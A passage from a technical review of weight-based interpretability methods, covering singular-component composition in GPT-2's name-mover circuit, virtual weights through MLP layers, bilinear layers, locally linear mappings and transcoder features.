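Splitting the heads into singular components made the links between them visible. Component 2 of head 8.6, written 8.6.2, composes far more strongly with head 9.9 than head 8.6's other components do, with a score about five standard deviations above their average. For comparison, the largest of 64 random draws from a bell curve is usually about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. One component also dominates in each of the other inhibition heads.

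In duplicate-token head 3.0, components 1 and 2 stand out when scored against 7.9.6, the main component of inhibition head 7.9. When Merullo and colleagues ran the model on long sequences of random tokens with some duplicates inserted, the values along these two directions separated duplicated tokens from the rest quite well, which fits the head's known role.

### Removing components and keeping them

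To find out whether the model uses these channels, Merullo and colleagues measured how well head 9.9 avoids attending to the repeated name. Their inhibition score is head 9.9's attention to "Mary", the correct answer, minus its attention to the first "John". The score is 1 if all the attention goes to "Mary" and 0 if the two names get equal attention.

They then set one singular value of an inhibition head's OV matrix to zero, rebuilt $W_O$ and $W_V$ from the edited decomposition, and reran the model. Removing the component with the highest composition score generally lowered the inhibition score by 7 to 14%, except in head 7.3, where the edit had little effect on its own. Drops of this size are reasonable because the edit removes only one of 64 components from one head, and the other inhibition heads still work.

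Merullo and colleagues repeated the test for the other components. In most of the inhibition heads, the effect was concentrated in one or two components, the same ones already identified from the composition scores. This agreement is good evidence because the composition scores are computed from the weights alone, while the inhibition scores are measured by running the model.

Another experiment bears more directly on ranking by singular value. Merullo and colleagues kept just one component in each inhibition head and removed the rest:

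| Kept in each inhibition head | Average inhibition score |
|---|---|
| All 64 components | about 0.7 |
| The component that composes best with head 9.9 | about 0.3 |
| Component 0, which has the largest singular value | 0.04 |

The components that compose best with head 9.9 preserve about 43% of the original score, compared with about 6% for the largest components.

However, the best-composing components are not especially weak. Components 7.9.6, 8.6.2 and 8.10.1 have the seventh, third and second largest singular values in their heads, so keeping the seven largest components of each head would keep all three. Each head's singular values narrow the search for the component that matters for head 9.9, but they do not identify it.

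The best-composing components don't account for the whole score either, since removing the others eliminates more than half of it. Some of the remaining score may also come from heads outside this group. The experiment covers one task and one reader in a small model, and Merullo and colleagues already knew which heads to examine. It therefore shows that ranking by singular value can fail badly, but not how often it does.

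### A signal for position

Whatever a head attends to, each of its singular components writes a fixed direction multiplied by some number. To find out what that number means, Merullo and colleagues replaced a head's entire output with one component's direction multiplied by a number they chose. They did this on 200 IOI prompts, half with "Mary" first and half with "John" first.

Setting component 8.10.1 to lower values made head 9.9 avoid the first name in the prompt, and higher values made it avoid the second. This happened whichever name was the correct answer, so the signal gives the position of the name to avoid, not its identity. Head 8.10's own attention could not have caused the switch because the edit overwrites that head's output. Editing random heads or components outside the channel did not have the same effect.

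Merullo and colleagues got a similar result with the two components of head 3.0. Adding a vector from the plane these components span to the residual stream at one of the names, just before the inhibition heads, changed which name head 9.9 avoided.

Makelov and colleagues (2024) argue that edits like these can mislead, because an edit to a subspace may change the output by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use. In response, Merullo and colleagues patched the inhibition channel with values from a slightly different prompt that calls for the other name. They measured the average share of the correct name's advantage over the wrong one that disappeared, and how often the model's answer switched.

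| What is patched | Advantage removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline from Makelov and colleagues | −8% | 0% |
| Inhibition components found from the weights | 97.5% | 35% |
| One vector fitted to this task using gradients | 111.5% | 45.1% |

The components found from the weights come fairly close to matching a vector fitted for this purpose. The comparison is not exact, because Merullo and colleagues patched several components and the fitted vector is a single direction. They conclude that these components are a primary mechanism for choosing the name. The result supports this, but the answer changes in only about a third of cases. Removing nearly all of the correct name's average advantage brings the two names close to a tie, and the answer changes only if the wrong name wins.

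### Using the channel to select items from a list

The inhibition heads are also active in ordinary web text from OpenWebText, where they mostly attend to earlier items in lists, as when the model has to continue "serotonin, dopamine, and". Merullo and colleagues therefore built a Laundry List task to test the channel with more than two items. The first sentence of each prompt lists 3 to 20 objects to buy. The second gives the order in which to buy them but leaves out the last, which the model must supply. GPT-2 small tends to answer with the last object in the first list, whether or not that is correct, and its accuracy falls as the lists get longer.

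Scaling one component was enough to choose between two names, but with more objects it only moved head 9.9's attention to the first or the last. Merullo and colleagues then varied 7.9.6, 8.6.2 and 8.10.1 together, setting each to every multiple of 10 from −100 to 100. The head attends to different places in the list in different regions of this three-dimensional space. Each extra object adds a wedge between the regions for the first and last objects. At around nine or ten objects, the wedges become small and start to break up.

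Merullo and colleagues next set the three components to values from the region for the correct object. Accuracy on lists of three objects rose from 64% to 86%. With eight objects it reached about 51%, roughly what the unedited model achieves with four. The edit requires knowing where the correct answer is, so it isn't a way to make the model better at the task. But it shows that the channel can direct attention to a chosen item, even though they found it using a task with two names.

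They also suggest that the crowded space explains why GPT-2 small fails on long lists. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because the wedges show what happens when a researcher sets the three values, and the model's errors could also come from computing the wrong values. Larger models also lose accuracy as lists grow, but more slowly, and Pythia-6.9B does well up to about ten objects. Merullo and colleagues do not claim that the same mechanism limits these models.

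### No dominant component in the induction link

The method failed on K-composition. No component stood out between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5, so Merullo and colleagues left this link out of their main experiments. An inhibition head only has to signal a position, but a previous-token head must pass on the identity of the previous token, which may take many directions. The heads may still communicate, but not mainly through one or two of the directions the SVD returned.

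Merullo and colleagues say they cannot cleanly compute Q- and K-composition scores for models with rotary position embeddings, such as Pythia-160M. They instead looked for the inhibition mechanism there by swapping activations between prompts, and found one inhibition head, 6.6, that feeds a mover head, 9.5. Again, a single component, 6.6.2, carries most of the signal. An induction head in layer 4 composes strongly with this component through V-composition, which suggests that induction heads, as well as duplicate-token heads, can supply the information about repeated names.

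Pythia's developers also published checkpoints from its training. Merullo and colleagues took component 6.6.2 from the finished model and found that adding it to the same head in earlier checkpoints strengthened inhibition, while subtracting it weakened inhibition. The component therefore has an effect in earlier weights as well as the final ones, although it came from a head they had already identified.

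### Searching from the weights alone

Merullo and colleagues also tried to find a circuit without running the model. Starting from component 7.9.6, they scored every earlier head as a possible source of its input and every later head as a possible reader of its output. Heads in the known IOI circuit stood out more clearly than when the starting point was the whole of head 7.9, which gave noisy scores. Merullo and colleagues say in one passage that this recovers almost the full circuit, and in another that it recovers a large part of it.

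The result is encouraging, but the researchers judged it by eye against a circuit they already knew. They did not set a threshold in advance and count how many heads above it were in the circuit. Their starting point also came from earlier work, which had identified head 7.9 as an inhibition head and head 9.9 as one of its readers. Without this knowledge, anyone searching for the circuit would have to choose among far more candidates. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, so scoring each writer's components separately gives 608,256 scores for each kind of composition. Some scores will be high by chance, and others will be high because they belong to circuits unrelated to the task.

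Merullo and colleagues tested whether the method could find something new by searching for other components that compose strongly with head 9.9's QK matrix. They found four that earlier circuit studies had not linked to this head: 6.1.1, 6.2.5, 6.7.3 and 8.3.0. Component 8.3.0 composes more strongly with head 9.9 than any component in any other head does, including the inhibition heads.

Yet removing 8.3.0 lowers the inhibition score on the IOI task by less than 0.01. The strongest connection in the weights contributes almost nothing to the behaviour that led Merullo and colleagues to study head 9.9. It may matter on other text, but we can't tell which text from the weights alone. In this case the strongest channel is also head 8.3's largest singular component, so ranking by singular value would have put it first.

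Merullo and colleagues then ran the model to work out what head 8.3 does. In ordinary text it often attends to words that could plausibly come next. They tested this with 84 pairs of prompts such as "I saw the book. I am reading the", in which the verb either suits the noun or does not. Head 8.3 gave the noun about 35% of its attention when the verb suited it and about 5% when it did not. Head 9.9 always passes a test for whether a head copies the tokens it attends to, but head 8.3 failed it. Head 8.3 seems to pick out relevant words without copying them itself.

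If head 8.3 passes this information to head 9.9 through component 8.3.0, changing the component's output should change where head 9.9 attends. Merullo and colleagues added −1000 times the component's output direction to the residual stream. Head 9.9's average attention to the token that head 8.3 had chosen rose only from 9% to 12%, and the effect varied greatly between examples. This may be partly because head 8.3 attends to the last token of a phrase, while a head that copies the phrase must start with the first. Merullo and colleagues used the weights to find a head worth examining, but their experiment does not establish a new circuit, and they leave the role of this connection open.

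Franco and Crovella, in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025), report that they can find the circuit for a particular prompt with a single run of the model, without needing a known starting component.

### Decomposing the product itself

Merullo and colleagues multiplied matrices to compute their scores, but they took their directions from the SVDs of individual heads. No published study appears to have taken the SVD of a head-to-head product in a pretrained model and interpreted its singular vectors, even though this would take little compute. In GPT-2 small, the calculation reduces to a 64 by 64 matrix.

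Two pieces of work come close. *Formalizing Composition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, writes the product of two heads in terms of their SVDs and discusses how to measure its strength. It describes an alternative score by Nick Turner and Jack Strand:

$$C'=\frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\sqrt{\sum_k \sigma_k^2 s_k^2}},$$

where $\sigma_k$ and $s_k$ are the two heads' singular values in order of size. This score reaches 1 when the two heads use the same directions and rank them in the same order. It corrects one weakness of the usual score, which is only 0.125 for two heads that share 64 directions with equal gains. But in the four-dimensional example it is still only 0.10, so it would miss a channel that runs through a weak component. The post is purely theoretical. The only result it mentions from pretrained models is preliminary work by Turner and Strand on the rank of head matrices in GPT-Neo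 and GPT-J.

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* decomposes composed matrices in pretrained models, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. It holds the input-dependent parts of the computation, such as the attention weights, fixed at their values for a given input. The model then becomes a set of linear maps, one for each input token, which together reproduce its output. These maps use very few dimensions, and one can read recognisable concepts from their singular vectors. But each map holds only for that input and combines all the paths from its token to the output, so its singular vectors don't show which head supplied a signal or which head read it.

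Taking the SVD of a head-to-head product could settle questions that component scores leave open. One concerns the two components of duplicate-token head 3.0. Write the inhibition component 7.9.6 as $\sigma u v^\top$. Its product with head 3.0 is

$$\sigma\,u v^\top \sum_\ell s_\ell a_\ell b_\ell^\top = \sigma\,u\Big(\sum_\ell s_\ell\,(v^\top a_\ell)\,b_\ell\Big)^{\!\top}.$$

This matrix has rank one, so 7.9.6 reads a single number from the output of head 3.0, and that number depends on one combination of the head's input directions. The two high scores might therefore belong to one channel that the SVD of head 3.0 splits between two components. If other components of the inhibition heads read different combinations, the channel is two-dimensional. The SVD of the product of head 3.0 with each complete inhibition head would distinguish these cases.

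The failed search for K-composition is similarly ambiguous. If the induction head read only one direction, an equal mixture of the previous-token head's 64 output directions, every component would score 0.125 and none would stand out. The scores would be the same if the induction head read all 64 directions equally. The product would have one nonzero singular value in the first case and, if the previous-token head's own gains were equal, 64 equal ones in the second.

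## Paths that pass through MLP layers

The links in the induction and IOI circuits run from head to head, but most of a transformer's weights are in its MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has twice as many weights as the attention layer before it. The MLP layer multiplies the stream vector by an input matrix, applies an activation function $\phi$ to each entry of the result, and multiplies by an output matrix. Leaving out biases,

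$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\phi(W_{\text{in}}\,x).$$

The entries in the middle are the layer's neurons. GPT-2 small has 3,072 of them in each layer.

Virtual weights can still be computed on either side of the neurons. The product $W_{\text{in}}W_{OV}$ gives the effect of a head's output on each neuron's input, and $RW_{\text{out}}$ gives the effect of each neuron's output on a later component with input weights $R$. The two products can't be combined into a single matrix for the whole path because the activation function lies between them.

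### Why the product changes with the input

The simplest common activation function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For a given input, each neuron therefore either passes its value on or outputs nothing, and

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,D(x)\,W_{\text{in}}\,x,$$

where $D(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. At any one input, the layer acts as a matrix, but inputs that activate different neurons give different matrices. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, for which the diagonal entries vary continuously between 0 and 1.

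The problem appears with just two neurons. Suppose an earlier component writes a number $a$ along $e_1$. Neuron 1 receives $a$ and writes along $e_2$, while neuron 2 receives $-a$ and writes along $e_3$. Two later components read the result, one along $e_2+e_3$ and the other along $e_2-e_3$.

| | Layer writes | Reader of $e_2+e_3$ receives | Reader of $e_2-e_3$ receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a>0$ | $a\,e_2$ | $a$ | $a$ |
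| $a<0$ | $-a\,e_3$ | $-a$ | $a$ |
| According to $W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$ | $a\,(e_2-e_3)$ | $0$ | $2a$ |

The fixed product is wrong for both readers. It shows no connection to the first reader, which actually receives the absolute value of $a$. For the second reader, it has the right sign but is twice as large as it should be, because it treats both neurons as active at once. The product's one output singular vector lies along $e_2-e_3$, a direction in which the layer never writes.

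Contributions from different writers also don't add linearly through an MLP layer. If one head writes 1 along $e_1$ and another writes −1, the first alone would make the layer write $e_2$ and the second alone would make it write $e_3$. Together they make it write nothing, rather than $e_2 + e_3$. Path expansion needs each path to contribute its own term, so listing more paths can't extend it through an MLP layer. For smooth computations, Tan and colleagues derive the size of the interaction between two paths that change a component's input by small vectors $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$. The joint effect on the task measure differs from the sum of the separate effects by about $\Delta_1^\top Q\,\Delta_2$, where $Q$ holds the second derivatives of the measure with respect to that input. Scoring the paths one at a time omits this term.

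### Multiplying through the activation function anyway

In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) multiplied adjacent weight matrices in InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier, despite the nonlinearities between them. They call the results expanded weights and compute them by taking gradients through the model, ignoring each nonlinearity or replacing it with the closest linear operation.

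Expanded weights sometimes give a simpler picture than the weights of individual layers. One neuron in the layer called mixed3b responds to black-and-white centres. Its strongest inputs are neurons that distinguish black and white from colour, but the weights to these neurons don't make the overall pattern obvious. The expanded weights from one layer further back show that, together, these inputs detect the absence of colour in the centre. Expanded weights also help with bottleneck layers, which reduce many channels to a few to save computation. Neurons in these layers often respond to several unrelated things, so it can be easier to skip them and look at the connections to the wider layer before.

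The same article describes a failure much like the two-neuron example. Some InceptionV1 neurons detect boundaries between fine and coarse texture, in either order, using input from fine-to-coarse and coarse-to-fine detectors. A neuron two layers back that responds to fine texture excites each of these detectors on one side and inhibits it on the other. Fine texture strongly excites or inhibits the boundary detector, depending on the context, but the expanded weights suggest that fine texture has hardly any effect, because adding up both kinds of detector cancels the excitation and inhibition.

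A small entry in such a product is therefore weak evidence that two neurons are unconnected. A large entry is more reliable evidence of a connection, although it can come from neurons that are never active together. Voss and colleagues suggest looking for the largest gradient that any input can produce between two neurons, or factoring the gradients from many examples to find the main cases. They leave both ideas for later work. They acknowledge that they usually examine only the largest weights and don't know how much the long tail of small ones matters.

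### Listing every input to the first MLP layer

At the start of a transformer, a nonlinearity causes less trouble, because there are only about 50,000 possible tokens. One can pass each token's embedding $e_t$ through the first MLP layer and record the result:

$$\hat e_t = e_t + \mathrm{MLP}_1(e_t).$$

If these effective embeddings are the columns of a matrix $\hat E$, a later head's token tables are $\hat E^\top W_{QK}\hat E$ and $W_UW_{OV}\hat E$. This requires no linear approximation of the activation function, because the layer is evaluated directly on a finite list of inputs.

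Leaving this step out can make a head look as if it does nothing. In the two-neuron example, suppose three tokens have embeddings with $a$ equal to 2, 1 and −3. The layer turns them into $2e_2$, $e_2$ and $3e_3$. A head that reads only $e_2$ and $e_3$ gets zero from all three original embeddings, so its ordinary token tables contain only zeros. But it gets a different nonzero input from each of the effective embeddings.

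The method has a narrow range. In GPT-2, an attention layer comes before the first MLP layer, so the MLP layer's real input also contains information from other tokens. One can omit that attention layer or let each token attend only to itself, but both are approximations. The inputs to later MLP layers depend on much more of the text, and there are too many possible inputs to list.

### Layers without an activation function

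A more drastic solution is to train models whose MLP layers can be written out exactly. Many current language models use gated layers, which compute two linear functions of the stream, apply a nonlinear function to one of them, and multiply the two entry by entry. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study the variant without the nonlinear function, called a bilinear layer. Its $k$-th neuron outputs

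$$(a_k^\top x)(b_k^\top x) = x^\top\big(a_kb_k^\top\big)x.$$

Suppose a later component reads the direction $u$. If neuron $k$ writes along $p_k$, the component receives

$$u^\top\mathrm{MLP}(x) = x^\top Q_u\,x, \qquad Q_u = \sum_k (u^\top p_k)\,\tfrac12\big(a_kb_k^\top + b_ka_k^\top\big).$$

Averaging $a_kb_k^\top$ with its transpose doesn't change the output, because the same $x$ multiplies the matrix on both sides. Stacking one such matrix for each output coordinate gives a third-order tensor (a three-dimensional array) that describes the layer completely.

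Since $Q_u$ is symmetric, it has real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and perpendicular eigenvectors $v_i$, so

$$u^\top\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i\lambda_i\,(v_i^\top x)^2.$$

The bilinear layer now composes exactly with both the matrix that writes its input and the matrix that reads its output. The reader's matrix supplies the directions $u$, and if a writer supplies $x = Wz$, the interaction matrix for $z$ is $W^\top Q_uW$. A bilinear neuron with $a_k = b_k = e_1$ squares the input's component along $e_1$, so it responds equally to positive and negative values, and its interaction matrix has an eigenvalue of 1. The tensor preserves this response, which no fixed matrix from input to output can represent.

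Pearce and colleagues first trained one-layer classifiers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and took each digit's row of the unembedding as $u$. Each digit has 512 eigenvectors, but keeping only a few of them lowers accuracy by just 0.01% or so. The leading eigenvectors look like pen strokes or whole digits, and those from separately trained models of the same size have cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to construct patterns. Adding these to images lowered accuracy much more than adding random rearrangements of the same patterns.

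One experiment uses a task with a known rule, taken from a public challenge to work out how a classifier labels images. The rule is to answer "true" if an image resembles a particular target or its photographic negative. A bilinear model trained on this task has one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector alone is enough to do the task. This is a good result, but the task suits the method because a squared term is large whether the input matches the eigenvector or its opposite, which is almost exactly the rule. The network in the original challenge was not bilinear, so the method could not have been applied to it.

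### A negation circuit in a small language model

Unlike a digit classifier, a language model has no short list of output directions to choose from, so Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to obtain features at the input and output of each MLP layer. They then computed how pairs of input features interact to produce each output feature.

The paper describes one circuit in a six-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. An output feature in layer 4 becomes active on words such as "not" and "never" and promotes positive words such as "good". Features for negation and features that promote negative words interact strongly with each other but barely with themselves, so the output feature needs both, much like a logical AND.

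The eigenvalues fit this picture. For two inputs,

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2,$$

so a pure AND gives one positive and one negative eigenvalue of equal size. The output feature has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Either kind of input alone contributes about equally to both terms, which cancel, while the two together mainly increase the positive one. Using only these two eigenvectors, the estimated activation has a correlation of 0.66 with the real one, and 0.76 when the feature is active.

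Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked this circuit. Their broader test covers three language models with up to 335 million parameters. When an output feature is active, using one eigenvector gives an average correlation of about 0.65, and using two gives a correlation above 0.75 for most features. These figures depend heavily on the autoencoder. In the largest model, training an autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although the autoencoder's other quality measures changed little. The low rank therefore depends on both the layer and the chosen features, and those features come from data even though the interactions come from the weights.

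When no features are available, one can flatten the tensor into a matrix with a row for each output dimension and a column for each pair of input dimensions, and take its SVD. On MNIST, the leading output direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal line (mainly 5). Pearce and colleagues did not find this method more informative than working digit by digit.

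Bilinear layers raise the loss only slightly in these small models. With the same data, the six-layer model reached a loss of 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with the usual gated layers. With the same training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. To convert an existing model, Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the nonlinearity from TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, while training it on 400 million tokens. Its loss ended about 0.05 above that of a control. Because this process produces a new model, findings about its weights may not apply to the original.

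### Decomposing several layers together

Studying a single bilinear layer can test whether an MLP's weights are readable, but not whether layers should be analysed together. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) addresses the second question by stacking bilinear layers into networks called χ-nets. With a constant 1 appended to each layer's input, a χ-net with $L$ layers computes a polynomial of degree up to $2^L$, and the whole network can be written as a tree of tensors.

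The algorithm first works upwards from the input, splitting each layer's weights into a factor with orthonormal rows and a small triangular factor, which it passes to the next layer. It then works back down, ranking the directions at each connection between layers by their contribution to the tensor of the whole network. For two ordinary matrices, this reduces to the SVD of their product, computed through a triangular factor as for pairs of heads, so the ranking combines both layers' gains and directions.

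Dooms and colleagues applied it to a three-layer model with 256 dimensions, trained to recognise digits in photographs of house numbers. They compared the effective number of dimensions at each connection with the number given by an SVD of each layer's tensor on its own:

| Connection | Each layer alone | All layers together |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding to layer 1 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| Layer 1 to layer 2 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
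| Layer 2 to layer 3 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| Layer 3 to output | 229.2 | 5.7 |

This is the clearest comparison of separate and joint decomposition among the trained networks discussed so far. No layer looks low-rank by itself, yet removing the roughly 70% of dimensions ranked lowest by the joint decomposition does not reduce accuracy, and removing 90% reduces it only slightly. The accuracy test matters because the ranking is computed from the weights alone and could have favoured directions that real images never activate.

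Part of the contrast arises because the last layer feeds only ten output classes, so at most ten dimensions there can affect the result. An SVD of the layer alone cannot reveal this limit. The added constant also partly explains the very low numbers at the first two connections. Without it they rise to about 14, which is still far below 83 and 166.

The joint decomposition also made the layers easier to interpret. In the first two, about 90% of the weight, measured by its square or another norm, is in interactions with the constant, which are linear. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the image almost as if the earlier layers were matrices, and the results look like digits. This shortcut may not work in a deeper model or one whose early layers have more complicated interactions.

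Ordinary ReLU networks scored 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points higher than χ-nets at every depth from one to four layers, so the χ-net paper's description of their accuracy as matching is generous. The four-layer χ-net (86.5%) was about level with the two-layer ReLU network (86.4%). Memory limits the method in wide models because the number of entries in each layer's tensor is roughly the cube of the width, or 69 billion at a width of 4,096. χ-nets also have no attention, so these results don't cover the softmax.

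### A linear map for one input

For models that already exist, one can compute a linear map for a single input, as in the work on equivalent linear mappings described above. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, an earlier version of that paper, freezes the attention weights, the divisors in the normalisation layers and one half of each gated MLP layer, in models up to a compressed Llama with 70 billion parameters. The model's final vector is then a sum over the input tokens,

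$$y = \sum_i J_i\,x_i,$$

with one square matrix $J_i$ for each token's embedding $x_i$. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the relative error is about one part in a million.

This accuracy says less than it seems to. Many matrices turn a given $x$ into a given $y$, so the result depends on which parts one freezes. Take a single bilinear neuron that outputs $x_1x_2$, with the input $(3,2)$ and the output 6. There are two natural ways to freeze it, and the ordinary Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives, gives a third row:

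| Linear map | Row | Applied to $(3,2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze $x_1$ | $(0,3)$ | 6 |
| Freeze $x_2$ | $(2,0)$ | 6 |
| Ordinary Jacobian | $(2,3)$ | 12 |

Both frozen maps reproduce the output exactly, but their input directions are perpendicular. The ordinary Jacobian doesn't reproduce the output, although it correctly predicts the effect of small changes to either input. All these maps agree for a ReLU neuron, but they differ in the gated layers of current models. The singular vectors of Golden's maps therefore describe one exact way to reproduce the output, and they may not be the directions to which the model is most sensitive.

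Most of Golden's results come from the sentence "The bridge out of Marin is the". Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most" as the next token, and the leading output directions correspond to words such as "most" and "one". One can also decompose the map from the input to the output of any layer. In the early layers, the singular vectors correspond to unintelligible tokens. In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, which completes the sentence with "Golden", they correspond first to bridges in general, then to places around San Francisco, and then to "Golden".

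To measure how many dimensions a map uses, Golden divides the sum of its squared singular values by the largest one squared. For the combined map from the input to a given layer, this number falls steadily with depth. For single layers it has a large peak near the end, so the combined map uses far fewer dimensions than some of the layers that make it up. However, long matrix products tend towards low rank even without special structure. A direction that each of 28 layers amplifies by 20% ends up 165 times stronger than one they leave unchanged. Repeating the calculation on an untrained model would help separate this effect from that of training.

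Golden also used these matrices to steer models. He computed a matrix for "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of "Here is a painting of the", and mixed the result into a middle layer of Qwen 3. This led the model to describe a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. The experiment was a pilot with a few examples, and we would expect this behavior from a matrix dominated by one component, because its output has nearly the same direction for any input.

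Freezing the attention weights hides Q- and K-composition, as it did when Elhage and colleagues reused saved attention patterns. In an induction circuit, the map would show the token being copied, but not the match between the previous-token head and the induction head's keys that selects it. The maps also can't predict what would happen on another prompt, where different neurons are active and the heads attend elsewhere. Golden notes that the matrix is extremely different even a short distance away in embedding space. Singular vectors from one sentence therefore can't provide evidence of a reusable channel, but finding the same ones on many prompts would.

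### Whether layers share singular vectors

Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, compare layers on a broader scale, using more than 30 pretrained models and prompts from six benchmarks. They use ordinary Jacobians, taken for one transformer block (an attention layer and the following MLP layer) at a time and without the part of the stream that passes straight through. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of one block at a given token, and let $U'_K$ and $V'_K$ hold the $K$ leading output and input singular vectors of another block's Jacobian. They compute

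$$A = U_K'^{\top}J\,V'_K, \qquad c = 1-\frac{\lVert A-S_K\rVert_F}{\sum_{k\le K}s_k},$$

where $S_K$ is the diagonal matrix of the $K$ largest singular values $s_k$ of $J$. If both blocks have the same leading singular vectors in the same order, $A$ equals $S_K$ and the coupling $c$ is 1.

This coupling appears across the layers of trained models but not untrained ones. In Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, it grows throughout training and becomes strongest between neighbouring layers. Across models, average coupling accounts for about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores and correlates with them more strongly than model size, depth or width does. Because coupling grows with training, better training could raise both coupling and scores without one causing the other.

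*Residual Alignment* (2024), an earlier study of image classifiers, found a similar pattern in a 34-layer residual network. During training, the leading singular vectors of its blocks aligned in a subspace with no more dimensions than there were classes. When the researchers removed the connections that carry each block's input past the block, the alignment disappeared.

Coupling is not the same thing as composition, though. It compares the output directions of one block with the output directions of another, and input directions with input directions. Composition depends on whether a later block reads what an earlier one writes, which is the comparison in $\Theta$. Suppose every block has the Jacobian $s\,uv^\top$, with $u$ and $v$ perpendicular. The coupling between any two blocks is perfect, but

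$$(s\,uv^\top)(s\,uv^\top) = s^2\,(v^\top u)\,uv^\top = 0,$$

so no block reads anything that another writes. Aubry and colleagues also define a matrix that compares input with output directions, which is the more relevant one here, but their main results concern $A$.

Another of their findings gives an indirect hint. If $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular in this example, each block adds the same vector to the stream, so the stream grows by equal steps. If $u$ and $v$ coincide, each block amplifies what the earlier ones wrote, and the stream grows by a factor of $1+s$ per block. In most of the trained models, the stream grows roughly exponentially with depth, while in untrained ones it grows by equal steps. Later blocks may therefore read some of what earlier blocks write along their leading directions. But the stream would also grow exponentially if each block wrote a larger output than the one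 before, so the growth rate is not conclusive evidence.

### Averaging over many inputs

One way to get beyond single prompts is to average the Jacobian over a body of text. For a ReLU layer, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}[J] = W_{\text{out}}\,\mathbb{E}[D]\,W_{\text{in}},$$

where each diagonal entry of $\mathbb{E}[D]$ is the fraction of inputs on which that neuron is active. The result is the plain product with every neuron weighted by how often it is in use.

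In the two-neuron example, if $a$ is positive half of the time, $\mathbb{E}[D]$ is half the identity. The reader of $e_2-e_3$ now receives $a$, which is correct. The reader of $e_2+e_3$ still receives 0, because its connection is +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the rest. Averaging $J^\top J$ instead of $J$ avoids this cancellation, because the squared connection is always 1. The eigenvectors of that average are the input directions with the largest mean squared effect. This method is close to the factoring of gradients that Voss and colleagues proposed, but the average no longer shows which sign applies on which input.

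The average connection through several MLP layers has to be computed by multiplying the layers' connections for each input, then averaging over inputs. Suppose a path runs through one neuron in each of two layers, all the weights along it are 1, and each neuron is active on half of the inputs. The average connection is 1/2 if the neurons are active on the same inputs and 0 if they are never active together. Multiplying the two layers' averages gives 1/4 in both cases.

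## Virtual weights between learned features

Like the SVD of a single matrix, the SVD of a product gives perpendicular directions, which can't separate features that overlap, such as the three at 120° in the earlier example. Any model that represents more features than it has dimensions has such overlaps. Multiplying by more matrices doesn't help, because it can't raise the rank.

Some algebra shows how much overlap to expect. Suppose a model sends $n$ features through a stream with $d$ dimensions. It writes feature $k$ along $w_k$, and a later component reads it along $r_k$. Ideally $r_j^\top w_k$ would be 1 when $j=k$ and 0 otherwise. The table of these numbers would then be the identity matrix, which has rank $n$. But the table is the product of an $n$ by $d$ matrix and a $d$ by $n$ matrix, so its rank is at most $d$. If $n$ is larger than $d$, some features must leak into the readers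 of others. A table with rank at most $d$ and a diagonal of ones has squared entries that sum to at least $n^2/d$, so the average squared leak is at least

$$\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}.$$

For 4,096 features in 256 dimensions, this gives a typical leak of at least 0.06. Each leak is small, but each reader has 4,095 of them, and their total squared weight is on average at least 15 times that of the one intended link. A model can tolerate this if few features are active at once and each reader has a threshold that discards weak inputs, but an SVD has no threshold, so it includes all the leaks.

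### Features that read and write

A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP layer that does use thresholds. Researchers train it to predict the layer's output from its input, with a penalty that keeps most of its features at zero on any given input:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx \sum_k z_k\,w_k, \qquad z_k = \phi(r_k^\top x + c_k).$$

Feature $k$ reads along $r_k$, its encoder direction, and writes along $w_k$, its decoder direction. The constant $c_k$ sets its threshold. If feature $s$ is in an earlier layer and feature $t$ in a later one, the virtual weight between them is

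$$V_{ts} = r_t^\top w_s.$$

No activation function lies between $z_s$ and the input of feature $t$, so this product describes the link exactly for every input, apart from layer normalisation. In the two-neuron example, the neurons already work like such features. Their virtual weights to the reader of $e_2+e_3$ are both 1, whereas the product of the whole layer's matrices was zero. The virtual weights correctly show that a signal reaches the reader whether $a$ is positive or negative.

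In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) inserted transcoders and sparse autoencoders into a model so that its OV and MLP computations became strictly linear from feature to feature. This let them calculate each feature's effect without a linear approximation, although the attention patterns still depend on the input through the softmax.

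Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer but can write to the outputs of several later MLP layers. They used it to trace how an 18-layer language model handles individual prompts. The virtual weight between two such features adds up everything that $s$ writes before $t$ reads:

$$V_{ts} = r_t^\top \sum_{l} w_s^{(l)},$$

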